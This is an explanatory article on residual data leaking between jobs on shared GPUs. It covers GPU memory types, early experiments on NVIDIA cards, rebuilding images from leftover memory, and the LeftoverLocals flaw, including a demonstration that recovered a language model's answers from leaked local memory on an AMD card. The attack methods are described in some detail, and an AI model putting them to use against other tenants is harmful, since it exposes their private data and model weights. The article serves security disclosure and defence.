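# Residual data leakage between jobs on shared GPU accelerators

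## How GPUs hold data and how jobs share them

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that carries out the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Manufacturers first built GPUs to draw images, but the design also suits machine learning and scientific simulation. Data-centre GPUs are expensive, so universities, companies and cloud providers pool them in clusters of servers called nodes, usually with several GPUs each. A job is a program, or a set of programs, that a user submits to run on resources the cluster reserves for it. When the job ends, another user's job gets the same GPUs. Users or organisations that share hardware in this way but have no reason to trust one another are called tenants.

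Residual data is data that a finished or paused program leaves in memory that a later program can receive. It leaks if the later program belongs to another tenant and reads the bytes before anything overwrites them. If a tenant runs an AI model, this data could include a prompt, an answer or some of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The obvious remedy is to clear, or scrub, the memory by overwriting it, usually with zeros, before another program can read it. Whether and when this happens depends on which of the GPU's memories holds the data.

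### Global memory, local memory and registers

A GPU contains many compute units, each with its own processors and a small amount of fast memory, and one large memory that all the units can access. For example, the version of NVIDIA's H100 data-centre GPU for large servers has 132 compute units (NVIDIA, 2022).

A GPU's largest memory is its global memory, which holds 80 GB on the H100. Programs keep anything large or long-lived there, including inputs, results and weights. A model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 14 GB, so five copies would fit.

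Local memory is the small, fast store inside each compute unit. *LeftoverLocals* (Trail of Bits, 2024) describes it as a software-managed cache, in which the program decides what to copy in, typically values from global memory that it will need repeatedly. An H100 has up to 228 KB of local memory per compute unit, or about 30 MB across the whole chip. In each unit, local memory shares 256 KB of physical storage with an ordinary cache. According to NVIDIA's *Tuning CUDA Applications for Hopper GPU Architecture*, a program can set the local share from 0 to 228 KB in fixed steps.

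A GPU program runs as thousands of parallel threads, and registers hold the values each thread is currently working on. A thread on an H100 can use at most 255 four-byte registers, or about 1 KB. But each compute unit has 256 KB of registers, and the whole chip has about 33 MB, slightly more than all its local memory combined.

The H100 also has a 50 MB cache, shared by all compute units, that holds copies of recently used global memory. Caches matter here mainly because one program can slow another down by competing for them.

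Vendors use conflicting names for these memories, and "local memory" is especially easy to misread. In OpenCL, a cross-vendor programming standard, it means the fast store inside a compute unit. NVIDIA calls that store shared memory and uses "local memory" for data private to one thread, which is physically stored in global memory, as NVIDIA's *Writing SIMT Kernels* explains. AMD's *Device hardware glossary* (2026) calls the fast store local data share, but notes that it is also called shared memory in HIP, AMD's own programming interface. LLVM's *User Guide for AMDGPU Backend*, the manual of a widely used compiler, matches OpenCL's names to AMD's. Below, "local memory" always has the OpenCL meaning.

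| OpenCL | NVIDIA | AMD |
|---|---|---|
| Global memory | Global memory, device memory | GPU RAM, VRAM |
| Local memory | Shared memory | Local data share (LDS); shared memory in HIP |
| Private memory | Registers and "local memory" | Registers and scratch |
| Compute unit | Streaming multiprocessor (SM) | Compute unit |
| Work-group | Thread block | Work-group, block |
| Work-item | Thread | Work-item, thread |

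Values in the private row can also end up in global memory. If a thread needs more registers than it can have, the compiler "spills" some values, meaning that the program writes them to global memory and reads them back later. A value that a programmer expects to be held only briefly in a register may therefore leave a copy in global memory, where different rules determine how long it stays.

### From allocation to exit

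When a job runs a neural network on an NVIDIA GPU, its process first opens a context, the record of the code it has loaded and the GPU memory it holds. The process then calls the function cudaMalloc to request a block of global memory from the driver, the software that controls the GPU. The block may still contain old data. NVIDIA's documentation of cudaMalloc includes the sentence "The memory is not cleared", as quoted in a reply in the OpenCV forum thread *When i release the gpumat from bufferPoll,but data is still in memory*. This means programmers can't count on the block containing zeros, but it doesn't settle whether the driver wipes a block that passes from one user's process to another's, as opposed to one that the same process frees and gets back.

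The job copies its weights and input from the CPU's memory into the block and launches a GPU kernel. A GPU kernel is a program that runs on the GPU, often for a fraction of a second, and is unrelated to an operating system kernel. Jobs launch many kernels, sometimes one for each layer of a neural network. Each kernel copies part of the data into local memory, computes in registers, writes its results back to global memory and ends.

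The end of a kernel is the first point at which data can outlive its use. NVIDIA's table of memory types gives shared memory and registers a lifetime of one kernel, but this is the period during which the program may rely on the data. It does not guarantee that the bytes are erased afterwards. Trail of Bits likewise write that local memory is "not specified to persist" from one kernel to the next, which does not require it to be cleared. Unless something clears it, the next kernel on that compute unit can read it, even if that kernel belongs to another user. Trail of Bits found this flaw on GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm and AMD and named it LeftoverLocals.

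Allocations in global memory last longer, keeping their contents until the program frees them or the application terminates. A job can free a block and keep running, in which case the block returns to the driver. On a GPU with several users, the driver could then assign that block to another user. When the process exits or crashes, the driver takes back all the memory the process still holds. Exit matters most for model weights, because a program that serves a model normally loads them once and keeps them in place until it stops. The memory may then still contain the complete model, or one GPU's share of it.

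A job could overwrite its global memory before freeing it, but not if it crashes or the cluster kills it first. Mittal, Abhinaya and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs*, pointed out that users had no way to erase some of the other data a GPU stored, such as kernel code, constants and certain arguments. Programmers also cannot easily wipe registers, because the compiler decides what goes into them. Reliable clearing therefore depends on the hardware, the driver or the cluster operator.

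On CPUs, this problem has long had a standard solution. An operating system allocates memory in pages, and Linux fills each new page with zeros before a process can see it. A build option lets programs request pages that haven't been cleared; without it, Linux ignores such requests. The option's help text, *Allow mmapped anonymous memory to be uninitialized*, mentions both a "huge performance boost" and "obvious security issues". Clearing memory therefore takes time on a CPU too, but the developers of Linux decided that ordinary systems should do it anyway.

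GPU memory lies outside that arrangement. Mittal and colleagues explain that once data has moved to the GPU, the driver manages it instead of the operating system. They added that vendors did not document what happened to freed memory, and concluded that GPU hardware and drivers did not erase it, so data persisted in global memory, local memory and registers. This fairly summarized experiments up to 2018 but may not hold for current drivers. Trail of Bits found only zeros in the local memory of the NVIDIA and Intel GPUs they tested.

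Trail of Bits knew of no common security specification for how GPUs must treat sensitive data. The closest they found is a clause in the specification of Vulkan, another cross-vendor programming interface. Under this clause, a Vulkan implementation must not break any operating system guarantee that one process cannot see another's memory. The clause applies the same guarantee to GPU memory as to CPU memory, at least for programs that use Vulkan, but LeftoverLocals showed that several products did not meet it.

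### Succession, time slices and side by side

How much any of this matters depends on how closely two tenants' programs meet.

In the simplest arrangement, jobs use a GPU one at a time, each starting after the previous one exits. The next job can find at most the data left in the global memory that the previous job released, and whatever the last kernel left in local memory and registers. Little remains if the previous job cleared its data before exiting or if its final kernels overwrote the sensitive values.

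Under time-slicing, several processes keep the same GPU open and take turns running on it. Trail of Bits report that platforms usually run one kernel to completion before starting the next, though they don't guarantee it. Kernels are short, so this keeps waiting times tolerable and avoids the overhead of interrupting a kernel partway through. Residual data can therefore pass to another process after a single kernel, rather than only after a whole job. Mittal and colleagues considered running only one context at a time an obstacle for attackers, because an attacker would get only the final snapshot of the previous process. However, an attacker who keeps getting turns collects a new snapshot each time, and these small snapshots add up over a long computation.

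Time slicing also affects global memory, because both processes keep their allocations there even while they wait. Address translation keeps those allocations separate. The hardware converts every address a program uses into a physical location through page tables, which only the driver should be able to change.

Programs can also run at the same time, sharing either a node or a single GPU. Under node sharing, a scheduling rule many clusters use, different users' jobs run on one node but usually on different GPUs. The alternative is exclusive allocation, which gives a whole node to one job or one user at a time. Sharing is closer when two tenants use a single GPU, for instance through Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), an NVIDIA hardware feature that divides one chip into up to seven partitions.

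Real clusters mix these arrangements. Two users may work on the same node at the same time while each of its GPUs runs jobs one at a time, so a tenant can infer very little about the exposure from the word "shared" alone.

### Three kinds of leak

Reading residual data is the most direct of the three. The attacker's program obtains memory, does not initialise it, and copies out whatever is there. The copy matches the victim's data to the bit but has no labels, so the attacker has to work out whether a stretch of numbers is part of a weight matrix, an intermediate result or rubbish. The attacker must receive the same physical memory after the victim has used it and before anything clears it, so clearing it between the two uses stops the attack completely. Global memory can be read long after the victim's job has ended. Local memory must be read quickly because the next kernel may overwrite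 the leftovers, so Trail of Bits required the attacker's program to be listening while the victim's was running.

A side channel lets an attacker infer what another program does from its effect on timing or shared hardware, without reading its data. In the textbook case, the running time of an encryption depends on the key, so someone who measures the time can narrow down the key. On a GPU, the attacker might time its own memory accesses to detect when another program is competing for the same cache. This requires a victim that is active during the measurement, hardware that both programs affect, and a method for turning noisy timings into a guess. Mittal and colleagues note that this is harder than on a CPU, partly because a GPU performs many encryptions at once and the slowest dominates the time that an observer can measure. Clearing memory does not help against a side channel, because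 the attacker never reads the victim's memory.

In a covert channel, two cooperating programs deliberately use the same physical effects to pass messages across a boundary that should keep them apart. One program creates contention and the other measures it. This does not give either program information about an unsuspecting neighbour. A covert channel is dangerous when one program already has access to secrets, for example as a malicious library inside the victim's job, and uses the channel to send them to the other.

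The last kind is broken protection of live memory. The victim still owns the memory and is using the data in it, but the attacker gains access through a driver error or by corrupting the page tables. Recent attacks corrupt the page tables with Rowhammer, a technique in which rapid, repeated access to some rows of a memory chip flips bits in neighboring rows. The attacker needs an actual defect and must exploit it while the victim's data is present. The attacker can also gain the most from this kind, because it can expose everything in global memory and sometimes allow changes to it. Clearing memory again doesn't help, because the system can't zero weights that a model is using.

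The literature does not always distinguish residual leakage from failures of live protection. Mittal and colleagues classify three early attacks on NVIDIA cards as information leakage. Two read leftover data, while the third used register spilling to read memory that another process had reserved and not yet released. By the definitions above, the third is a failure of live protection, and zeroing all freed memory would not have stopped it.

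How jobs share hardware largely determines which kinds of problem can occur. When jobs run strictly one after another on a GPU, residual data is the main worry, because no victim is present to time or attack. When jobs take turns in time slices or run side by side on one GPU, the other two kinds also become possible. Tenants on different GPUs in one node fall somewhere in between, because they have separate GPU memories but may still compete for the node's processors and internal connections.

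### What an attacker needs

The Trail of Bits attack required only the ability to run GPU programs on the victim's machine, which normally takes no special privileges, and its core fits in fewer than ten lines of code. Mittal and colleagues had made the same observation about unprivileged users six years earlier. On a cluster, this requirement is hardly a barrier, since accounts exist to let users run their own code on GPUs. Containers, the sealed packages in which many clusters run their users' software, did not stop attackers from reading local memory.

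The victim would probably not notice the attack. Programming standards treat reading uninitialised memory as undefined behaviour, but GPUs generally do not check for it or log it, and the attacker's kernel looks like any other short computation from the outside.

An attacker also needs to run on the same GPU as the victim. The scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to nodes, chooses the machine, and an ordinary user may have little control over which jobs ran there earlier or run there at the same time. In commercial clouds, sharing a GPU with a victim in a way that exposes data may not be possible at all. Trail of Bits thought it unlikely that large providers let customers share a GPU without partitioning it, but had no conclusive evidence because providers publish little about their set-ups. It did observe the leak on multi-user Linux servers.

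Side channels and attacks on live memory can start from the same ordinary account, but they require far more skill and preparation than reading leftover data, and the preparation is often specific to one GPU model. A node administrator is a different kind of adversary, who doesn't need leftover data. NVIDIA added confidential computing to the H100 partly to defend against such administrators. This mode protects data even from the software that controls the machine.

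## The first experiments on NVIDIA cards, 2013 to 2017

In January 2011, Granovsky reported to a security mailing list that NVIDIA's Linux driver gave programs "pinned" memory without first setting it to zero (*CUDA drivers/Linux security hole*, 2011). Pinned memory is a region of the CPU's memory that the GPU can access directly. Granovsky's test program read large fragments of files that other users were reading or writing. According to the website VizWorld, NVIDIA already knew about the flaw and had a patch, which the site expected in the 270.18 beta driver.

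### Two processes and four vectors

Two years later, Di Pietro, Lombardi and Villani (2013), in *CUDA Leaks*, looked for the same weakness in the GPU's own memory. Their attacks used only standard code for CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for general computing on its GPUs, and ran without administrator rights. They tested two Linux machines. One had a Tesla C2050, a scientific computing card from NVIDIA's Fermi generation, with 5 GB of global memory and CUDA driver version 4.2. The other had a GeForce GT 640, a consumer card from the newer Kepler generation, with 2 GB of global memory and driver version 5.0.

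The global memory test used an honest process, Pa, and a spying process, Pb. Pa allocated four 64 KB vectors, V1 to V4, with cudaMalloc. It filled V1 and V2 with consecutive numbers and launched a kernel that copied V1 into V3 and V2 into V4. Pa then terminated, which released its memory. Pb started and allocated four vectors of the same size without initializing them. It ran the same kernel and copied V3 and V4 back to the CPU. They contained exactly Pa's numbers. Pb's kernel had overwritten V3 and V4 with the contents of V1 and V2, so the numbers must already have been in the blocks that Pb received as V1 and V2.

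Pb recovered all of the data only when it requested exactly as much memory as Pa had released. With other amounts, Pb recovered part of the data. The driver is closed-source and the paper doesn't explain the difference, but it probably comes from how the driver allocates memory. An allocator that starts from the same state and receives the same requests in the same order will normally assign the same locations, so each new vector occupies the memory of an old one. A smaller request doesn't cover all the old data, and a request of a different size may cause the driver to place the block elsewhere.

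The attacker probably did not need to allocate exactly as much memory as the victim. Mittal and colleagues describe another experiment, by Bellekens and others, in which the attacker allocated the same amount or more and recovered some or all of the data. They also mention that Pa and Pb exchanged messages over Unix sockets to keep their turns in order, so the victim in the four-vector test helped with the timing.

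Di Pietro and colleagues then tried a more realistic victim, a publicly available program that performs AES encryption on the GPU. They had it repeatedly encrypt the first 4 KB of the *Divine Comedy* with a fixed 128-bit key. The attacker requested all the global memory it could get, searched it for the text or for pieces of the key, and zeroed it afterwards so that no leak would count twice. The researchers ran this search 100 times per round, for 50 rounds on each card, and rebooted the machine between rounds. On average, 30% of searches succeeded on the GeForce and 12% on the Tesla.

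The attacker knew in advance what the text and the key looked like, and a search counted as a success if it found the whole text or just some words of the key. The researchers pointed out that a real attacker could narrow down the candidates for an unknown key, because keys look more random than most data in memory. The attacker saw only the final state of the victim's memory, but the original text was still there because the program had stored the encrypted version elsewhere. If the program had encrypted the text in place, the attacker would have found only the ciphertext.

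### Local memory and spilled registers

Local memory leaked only while the victim was still running. Pa ran a kernel 50 times to fill the local memory of every compute unit (48 KB per unit on the Tesla and 16 KB on the GeForce) with known numbers. Pb also ran a kernel 50 times. Its kernel reserved the same amount of local memory, wrote nothing to it and copied its contents to global memory. Pb recovered everything, but only if its kernel ran before Pa's process ended. On both cards, the CUDA runtime, the software library that Pa used to control the GPU, zeroed local memory before the process exited but did not clear global memory.

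Pb also received the numbers in the order Pa had written them. This surprised the researchers, because the GPU might have distributed the work among its compute units differently each time. They made each group of threads record which unit it ran on and found that the GPU assigned the first groups in a fixed sequence, which on the Tesla began 0, 4, 8, 12. An attacker could therefore put the pieces from different units in the right order.

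The register attack in *CUDA Leaks* worked only on the GeForce, where it let one process, Pb, read memory that another, Pa, had allocated and not yet freed. Pb's code declared more than 8,000 registers, far more than the card could provide, so the compiler spilled the excess to global memory. Pb then read these registers without having written to them, and some of the reads returned Pa's data. The researchers could recognise it because they had zeroed the GPU's memory beforehand and Pa had then filled its own part with a distinctive pattern.

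When Pb read 32 KB of registers and Pa held 32 MB of memory, two rounds exposed 64 KB. In a longer test, the number of exposed locations grew tenfold between 1,000 and 10,000 rounds. The researchers inferred that a patient attacker could potentially read everything Pa had allocated, but this was an extrapolation because the locations they reached were 32 bytes apart. Pb could not change the data. In 1,000 runs, it tried to overwrite the exposed locations while Pa computed hashes, and every hash was correct. These leaks did not involve values left in the registers themselves, a separate problem that researchers examined in 2024.

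### Reboots, resets and error correction

The AES test had used a reboot to separate one round from the next, but it was unclear which kinds of restart removed old data. In March 2014, Maurice, Neumann and colleagues tested this systematically in *Confidentiality Issues on a GPU in a Virtualized Environment*, and extended the question to virtual machines. A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer, and several can run on one server under a hypervisor, the software that keeps them apart. Cloud providers such as Amazon usually gave a VM that needed a GPU the whole card, an arrangement called passthrough. When the VM shut down, the hypervisor could assign the card to the next customer's VM.

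The researchers wrote one program that put recognisable strings into global memory and then freed it, and another that allocated memory and searched it for those strings. Between running the two, they switched users, did some kind of restart or replaced the VM. They ran the tests with error-correcting code (ECC) on and off. ECC stores extra check bits with the data so that the GPU can detect and repair memory errors, and it took up 12.5% of the memory on their Tesla card, a Kepler model. The table gives their results for programs that used CUDA, on a physical machine and in VMs in their laboratory.

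| Between writing and searching | ECC on | ECC off |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to another user | Leak, depending on persistence mode | Leak |
| Soft reboot of the machine or VM | No leak | Leak |
| GPU reset with NVIDIA's nvidia-smi tool | No leak | Leak |
| Old VM destroyed, new VM started | No leak | Leak |
| Hard reboot, with the power off | No leak | No leak |

Persistence mode keeps the driver loaded when no program is using the GPU, so the next program starts faster. On the physical machine with ECC on, one user could read another's data if persistence mode was on, but not if it was off. With persistence mode off, the driver loaded anew for each program, and Maurice and colleagues inferred that loading it with ECC on cleared the memory. With ECC off, loading the driver cleared nothing. They concluded that the clearing was a side effect of error correction and not a security measure. This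 makes sense because check bits are useful only if they match the data beside them, so the memory needs known contents at the start.

An older Quadro card without ECC kept its data through everything except a hard reboot, with both NVIDIA's driver and Nouveau, an open-source alternative.

The leak between VMs was the most worrying result for cloud users. With ECC off, a new VM could read what a destroyed VM had left on the card, under both Xen and KVM, two widely used hypervisors. Amazon's GPU machines had ECC on and persistence mode off by default, which should have cleared the memory. But a customer could disable ECC to gain memory, and the researchers imagined an attacker offering other customers a VM image with ECC disabled. They didn't try this, because they would have had to rent many machines with no guarantee of getting a victim's old GPU. Amazon's security team told them it already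 dealt with such concerns before giving a machine to a new customer. The study found no leak between Amazon customers.

The researchers also read GPU memory without going through CUDA. A user with administrator rights on a physical machine could move a 1 MB window across the card's entire memory and copy out each piece, bypassing the address translation that normally separates programs. In VMs under Xen and on Amazon, the same method returned only meaningless values because the hypervisor emulated the necessary control registers.

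The researchers used this method to test a common-sense remedy, overwriting the memory after a job ends. They ran a CUDA program, stopped it, and then ran another that allocated and overwrote as much memory as it could. When they copied out the whole memory through the window, part of the first program's data was still there. CUDA doesn't guarantee that one program can obtain all the free memory, and fragmentation can leave gaps that the second program doesn't overwrite.

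### Rebuilding pictures from leftover bytes

The early tests planted data that the attacker could recognise, but data left behind by real programs has no such markers. In 2014, Lee and others could only infer which of a set of known websites a victim had visited, using the distribution of colours in GPU memory. Zhou, Diao and colleagues recovered the pictures themselves in *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (2016). They ran Google Chrome, Adobe Reader and the image editor GIMP on AMD cards, and only the scientific computing program Matlab on an NVIDIA card, a GTX 750 with driver 340.29.

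The attacking program first filled all the GPU memory it could reach with the byte 0xff, which represents white in an image. It then ran in the background and repeatedly checked how much memory was free. A sudden increase suggested that another program had just released some, so the attacker copied the memory and looked for changes. It divided the copy into 4 KB blocks, discarded those that contained only 0xff or only zeros, and joined neighbouring blocks that remained.

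The attacker next had to tell pictures from other data. Programs usually store a pixel as four bytes, three for colour and one for transparency. The researchers surveyed many images and found that the transparency byte was nearly always 0x00 or 0xff. The attacker treated a block as part of a picture if enough of the first or last bytes in its groups of four had one of these values.

The attacker still didn't know the picture's width, and without it the pixels are one long line. Suppose a picture has *n* rows of *m* pixels, with *s* stray pixels in front of it. The pixel in row *i* and column *j*, counting from zero, is then at position *s* + *i* × *m* + *j* in the line, and the attacker must find *m* and *s*.

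Neighbouring rows of a picture usually look alike, so the line nearly repeats itself every *m* pixels. A Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves of different frequencies, reveals this repetition. If the line contains only the picture, the pattern repeats *n* times and the strong frequencies are multiples of *n*. Dividing the length of the line by *n* then gives the width, *m*. Stray pixels at the ends change the spacing of these frequencies, but there are still *m* of them. The researchers therefore applied a second Fourier transform to the result, and the width appeared as a peak at *m*.

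If the attacker arranges the pixels in rows of the right width but starts at the wrong pixel, the picture wraps around, and its left and right edges meet somewhere in the middle. The algorithm finds the two neighbouring columns that differ most, treats the boundary between them as the true edge and removes the stray pixels before it. In tests on one machine, it recovered all 29 photographs at every size from 1024 × 768 down to 64 × 48. Because the method depends on how pictures look, it can't rebuild random noise, and it probably wouldn't find the row length of a table of numbers whose neighbouring rows are unrelated.

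The data an attacker could see depended on how each program used the GPU. Chrome draws a page in small tiles, so its leftover data came in fragments. After a user opened a Gmail inbox, the researchers recovered 113 images, which showed details including the user's email address, message senders and the beginnings of subject lines. A test with online banking exposed an account balance, a card number and transaction details. Adobe Reader left strips of text and pieces of figures, some from pages that were not on screen at the time.

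GIMP used the GPU only if the user turned on acceleration. With it on, some image filters left nothing useful in GPU memory, while others left almost the entire picture. Matlab left large fragments of the picture, flipped along the diagonal because it stores arrays column by column. The Matlab test was the study's only demonstration with everyday software on an NVIDIA card, and the user had to move the picture to the GPU explicitly.

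Zhou and colleagues also tested passthrough on their own server, which had an AMD Radeon R7 250X. The attacker's VM marked the GPU memory and shut down. The victim's VM then loaded the 29 photographs and shut down. The attacker's VM started again and recovered 25 photographs completely and two in part, but missed two. The researchers attributed the losses to the longer delay, which gave other activity time to overwrite the data. The experiment confirmed on an AMD card what Maurice and colleagues had found on NVIDIA hardware, but it didn't involve a commercial cloud, where a provider may clear the card between customers.

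### Proposed remedies and NVIDIA's answers

The researchers mostly wanted NVIDIA to solve the problem. Di Pietro and colleagues thought application programmers should zero memory where they could, but noted that many use high-level tools that hide the GPU code, and that those who write it themselves usually care most about speed. They suggested that kernels clear local memory before they end, which added 0.27 milliseconds on the Tesla and 1.66 on the GeForce in their tests. For global memory, they proposed that the CUDA runtime zero each block before giving it to a program. In tests on blocks of 16 to 512 MB, the added time grew in proportion to the block's size, and grew faster on the GeForce, which had 2 compute units to the Tesla's 14. Register spilling needed a driver fix that only NVIDIA could supply.

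Maurice and colleagues pointed out that clearing a block when a program requests it doesn't stop an attacker who reads memory without requesting any, as they had done through their 1 MB window. Clearing the block when a program frees it would stop such an attacker. For Tesla cards, they recommended turning ECC on and then reloading the driver or resetting the GPU, which required no new software. They also urged cloud providers to clear GPU memory before giving a machine to a new customer.

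Neither paper reports a reply from NVIDIA, although both teams thanked the company for a donation. In the peer-reviewed version of their study, published in 2017, Zhou and colleagues wrote that they knew of no mainstream GPU vendor that had released a patch for the problems found in earlier work. They thought vendors considered the risk low because previous attacks had recovered so little data.

NVIDIA did respond to a case outside academia. In 2016 a developer, Evan Andersen, reported that a game's loading screen on his Mac had shown a pornographic page he had viewed earlier in Chrome's private browsing mode. NVIDIA blamed memory management in Apple's operating system, and a spokesperson quoted in IT Pro's *Nvidia blames Apple OS X for re-appearing porn glitch* said that the driver followed the operating system's policies and was "working as expected". The spokesperson said the company had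 not seen the problem on Windows, where application data is cleared before other programs receive the memory. According to TechWeekEurope's *Incognito Bug Reveals All Your Private Browsing Secrets*, Andersen had told NVIDIA and Google about the bug two years earlier. NVIDIA had apparently acknowledged it without fixing it, while Google declined to act because private browsing was not meant to protect people from other users of the same computer.

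NVIDIA replied that the operating system was responsible for clearing leftover data. The researchers had argued that the driver took over this task once data reached the GPU. The quoted statement covered macOS and Windows, but the experiments on NVIDIA cards all ran on Linux, which most clusters use.

### Old cards and present drivers

The NVIDIA cards in these studies are all from the Fermi, Kepler and Maxwell generations, and the software is just as old. The researchers tested closed drivers without seeing the source code, so their results show only how those versions behaved. NVIDIA could have changed what the driver clears in any later release without changing its documentation of cudaMalloc, so newer tests are needed to establish what current drivers clear.

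In the 2014 study, the same card with the same driver leaked or did not leak depending on ECC and persistence mode, two settings that an administrator can change. A test that found no leak on a current GPU would apply to another cluster only if the testers recorded both settings and whether the memory had passed between processes, users or virtual machines.

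## LeftoverLocals and AMD's fix

In the summer of 2023, Tyler Sorensen, a professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, who also worked for the security company Trail of Bits, tested the local memory of GPUs from seven manufacturers. The earlier experiments on local memory had used only NVIDIA cards. Sorensen's tests revealed a security flaw called LeftoverLocals (CVE-2023-4969), which he and his colleague Heidy Khlaaf described when Trail of Bits disclosed it on 16 January 2024.

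### The listener and the writer

The test uses two programs, a writer and a listener, that run as separate processes on one GPU. The writer launches a GPU kernel that fills all the local memory with a known number, such as 123, and then ends. The listener launches a kernel that reserves as much local memory as the GPU allows, writes nothing to it, and copies its contents to global memory. The listener's CPU code then searches the copy for that number. Both programs repeat these steps so that their kernels take turns on the GPU. If the listener reliably finds the writer's number, the GPU has the flaw.

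The two kernels are only a few lines long, but compiler optimisations interfered with them. Programming standards leave the result of reading uninitialised memory undefined, so a compiler may remove the read. It may also remove the write, since the writer never uses the number again. The researchers marked the local memory as "volatile", which discourages the compiler from removing accesses to it, and had the writer fetch its number from global memory instead of using a constant. They found some of the other tricks they needed by trial and error. A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because a listener could also find nothing if the compiler had changed it.

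During the test, the writer's process is still running but the kernel that wrote the number has ended, so the listener reads residual data. The note from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, describes a broader impact than this test can show, because it includes data that another kernel "is currently processing".

Trail of Bits needed several versions of the test because no single programming interface works on every device. They wrote command-line programs for Vulkan and OpenCL, an Android app, and an app for Apple's phones and computers. They say they tested 11 devices, but their tables list 14, eight of which leaked.

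| Vendor | Devices tested | Result | Vendor's position in early 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | Radeon RX 7900 XT, Radeon RX 6700 XT, Ryzen 7 5700G | Leak | Confirmed the flaw, still working on a remedy |
| Apple | iPhone 12 Pro, third-generation iPad Air, MacBook Air (M2) | Leak | Fixes in A17 and M3 chips |
| Qualcomm | Phones with Snapdragon 8 Gen 2 and Snapdragon 835 | Leak | Firmware patch for some devices |
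| Imagination | One Motorola phone | Only zeros | Fix in its December 2023 development kit |
| Arm | One Samsung tablet, two Google Pixel phones | Other values, but not the writer's number | Not affected |
| NVIDIA | GeForce RTX 4070 | Only zeros | Not affected |
| Intel | One NUC mini-computer | Only zeros | No reply to Trail of Bits |

Arm told CERT/CC that the stray values came from memory that the listener's own process had used before. The one phone with an Imagination GPU that Trail of Bits tested returned only zeros, but Google found the leak on other Imagination GPUs. A clean result on one device is therefore weak evidence about the rest of a vendor's range. This matters for NVIDIA, because its only device in the test was a consumer card. NVIDIA told CERT/CC that its developers had investigated and found the company unaffected. Trail of Bits speculated that the earlier academic attacks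 had alerted NVIDIA to the problem. None of the 14 devices was a data-centre GPU, so the disclosure includes no independent measurement of a card such as the H100, only NVIDIA's statement.

Microsoft told CERT/CC that it considered the behaviour "by design" and closed its case, although one of the leaking AMD cards had run under Windows 11.

Trail of Bits reported the flaw to CERT/CC on 8 September 2023 and planned to publish on 11 December, but moved the date to January because vendors asked for more time. In total they had 125 days, compared with the customary 90. AMD acknowledged the report within a week. On 10 January, Trail of Bits retested some Apple devices and found that the iPad no longer leaked but the MacBook still did. Apple did not respond until 13 January, three days before publication. AMD had no fix ready on the day of publication, though Google planned to release versions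 of ChromeOS that day with mitigations for AMD and Qualcomm chips.

### Reconstructing a chatbot's answers

To test what the flaw could expose in practice, the researchers attacked a language model running on the Radeon RX 7900 XT, a large consumer card. The victim was chatting with wizardLM-7B, a public model with about 7 billion weights, through llama.cpp, an open-source program for running such models. The attacker, a second process on the same machine, tried to reproduce the model's answers.

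The card has 84 compute units with 64 KB of local memory each, so one run of the listener's kernel can copy at most 84 × 64 KB, or about 5.5 million bytes. The model has 33 layers, and each involves a matrix multiplication on the GPU. If the attacker runs the kernel after every layer, it collects 33 × 5.5 MB, or about 181 MB, which is the figure Trail of Bits give for each query. They seem to have calculated this figure rather than measured it, in which case it assumes that the attacker gets to read after every layer. It also covers only one pass through the model. A language model repeats the pass for each token (a word or part of a word) in its answer, so a long answer gives the attacker many more chances to read.

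Only part of the 181 MB consists of weights. In each layer, the GPU multiplies a matrix of weights by the previous layer's output, and both are usually too large for local memory. Fast code libraries therefore cut them into tiles, then load and multiply a few tiles at a time. When the kernel ends, local memory holds only a sample of each matrix. Trail of Bits estimated this sample at about 2.5 MB of weights and 2.5 MB of input data per layer, or around 80 MB of weights over all 33 layers. Many of the layers have hundreds of megabytes of weights and inputs, so an attacker can't rebuild the model from this sample.

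The researchers therefore proposed identifying the model instead of stealing it. Developers publish the weights of many models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, so an attacker can compare the stolen sample with these weights, find the matching model and download all of it. Trail of Bits assumed that this comparison would be straightforward and did not report testing it on a set of candidate models. The assumption seems reasonable, since 80 MB is a very large sample for telling one model's weights from another's. The comparison fails if the owner has never published the model, so secret weights are a harder target.

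Once the attacker has the whole model, a few kilobytes per token are enough to reconstruct the answer. The model's last layer, called the output layer, turns the result of all the earlier layers into a score for every token that the model knows. The calculation is

*y* = *W* × *x*

where *W* is a matrix of weights, *x* is the layer's input and *y* is the list of scores. In slides for a 2024 talk, Sorensen of Trail of Bits gave the sizes for this model: *W* has 32,001 rows and 4,096 columns, and *x* has 4,096 numbers. Each row of *W* belongs to one token. To get that token's score, the GPU multiplies each number in the row by the corresponding number in *x* and adds up the results. The program then uses the scores to choose the next token.

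The matrix takes up about 128 MB, more than 20 times the card's entire local memory, but the attacker doesn't need to steal it because the downloaded copy contains the same matrix. Only *x* depends on the victim's conversation. Trail of Bits put its size at 4 KB, which allows one byte for each of the 4,096 numbers. Even at four bytes each, *x* would take up only 16 KB and fit into one compute unit's local memory. An attacker who copies *x* can multiply it by *W* on another machine and get the same scores. If the program always chooses the highest-scoring token, the attacker can identify that token and repeat the procedure to recover the answer token by token. If the program chooses at random among several likely tokens, as chatbots often do, the attacker could not always tell from the scores alone which one it chose.

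Loading *x* into local memory once and reusing it saves time, because the GPU needs all of *x* for every row of *W*. When code does this, an attacker can find the whole of *x* in one piece after the kernel ends. To pick it out from the other leftover data, the researchers looked for 4 KB of floating-point numbers with zeros on both sides. In their tests, this pattern belonged to the output layer nearly every time. They expected that an attacker would have to adjust the pattern for other models and GPUs.

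### Limits of the demonstration

The victim ran a modified version of llama.cpp. The standard code for multiplying a matrix by a vector kept partial sums in local memory and combined them at the end, instead of storing all of *x* there. The researchers replaced this code with their own, which followed the usual advice for fast GPU programs. They mentioned, but did not demonstrate, a more complex method using linear algebra that would achieve the same result without the change. Presumably, since the attacker already knows *W*, it would treat each partial sum as an equation in the unknown numbers of *x* and solve enough of these equations together. The experiment shows that a model leaks its answers if its code follows a common style of optimisation, but not how well the attack would have worked on the version of llama.cpp that people used at the time.

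The attacker also had to run alongside the victim and read *x* before another kernel overwrote it. The researchers made the listener fast by using few threads and little memory, and they reported almost no obvious slowdown from constant listening. They still did not recover every token correctly. The listener recorded the same token twice when it ran twice in a row, and missed a token when it ran too late. Sometimes it read other data as *x* and produced a junk word, or read a damaged copy of *x* and produced a related word, such as "Facebook" in an answer that mentioned other companies.

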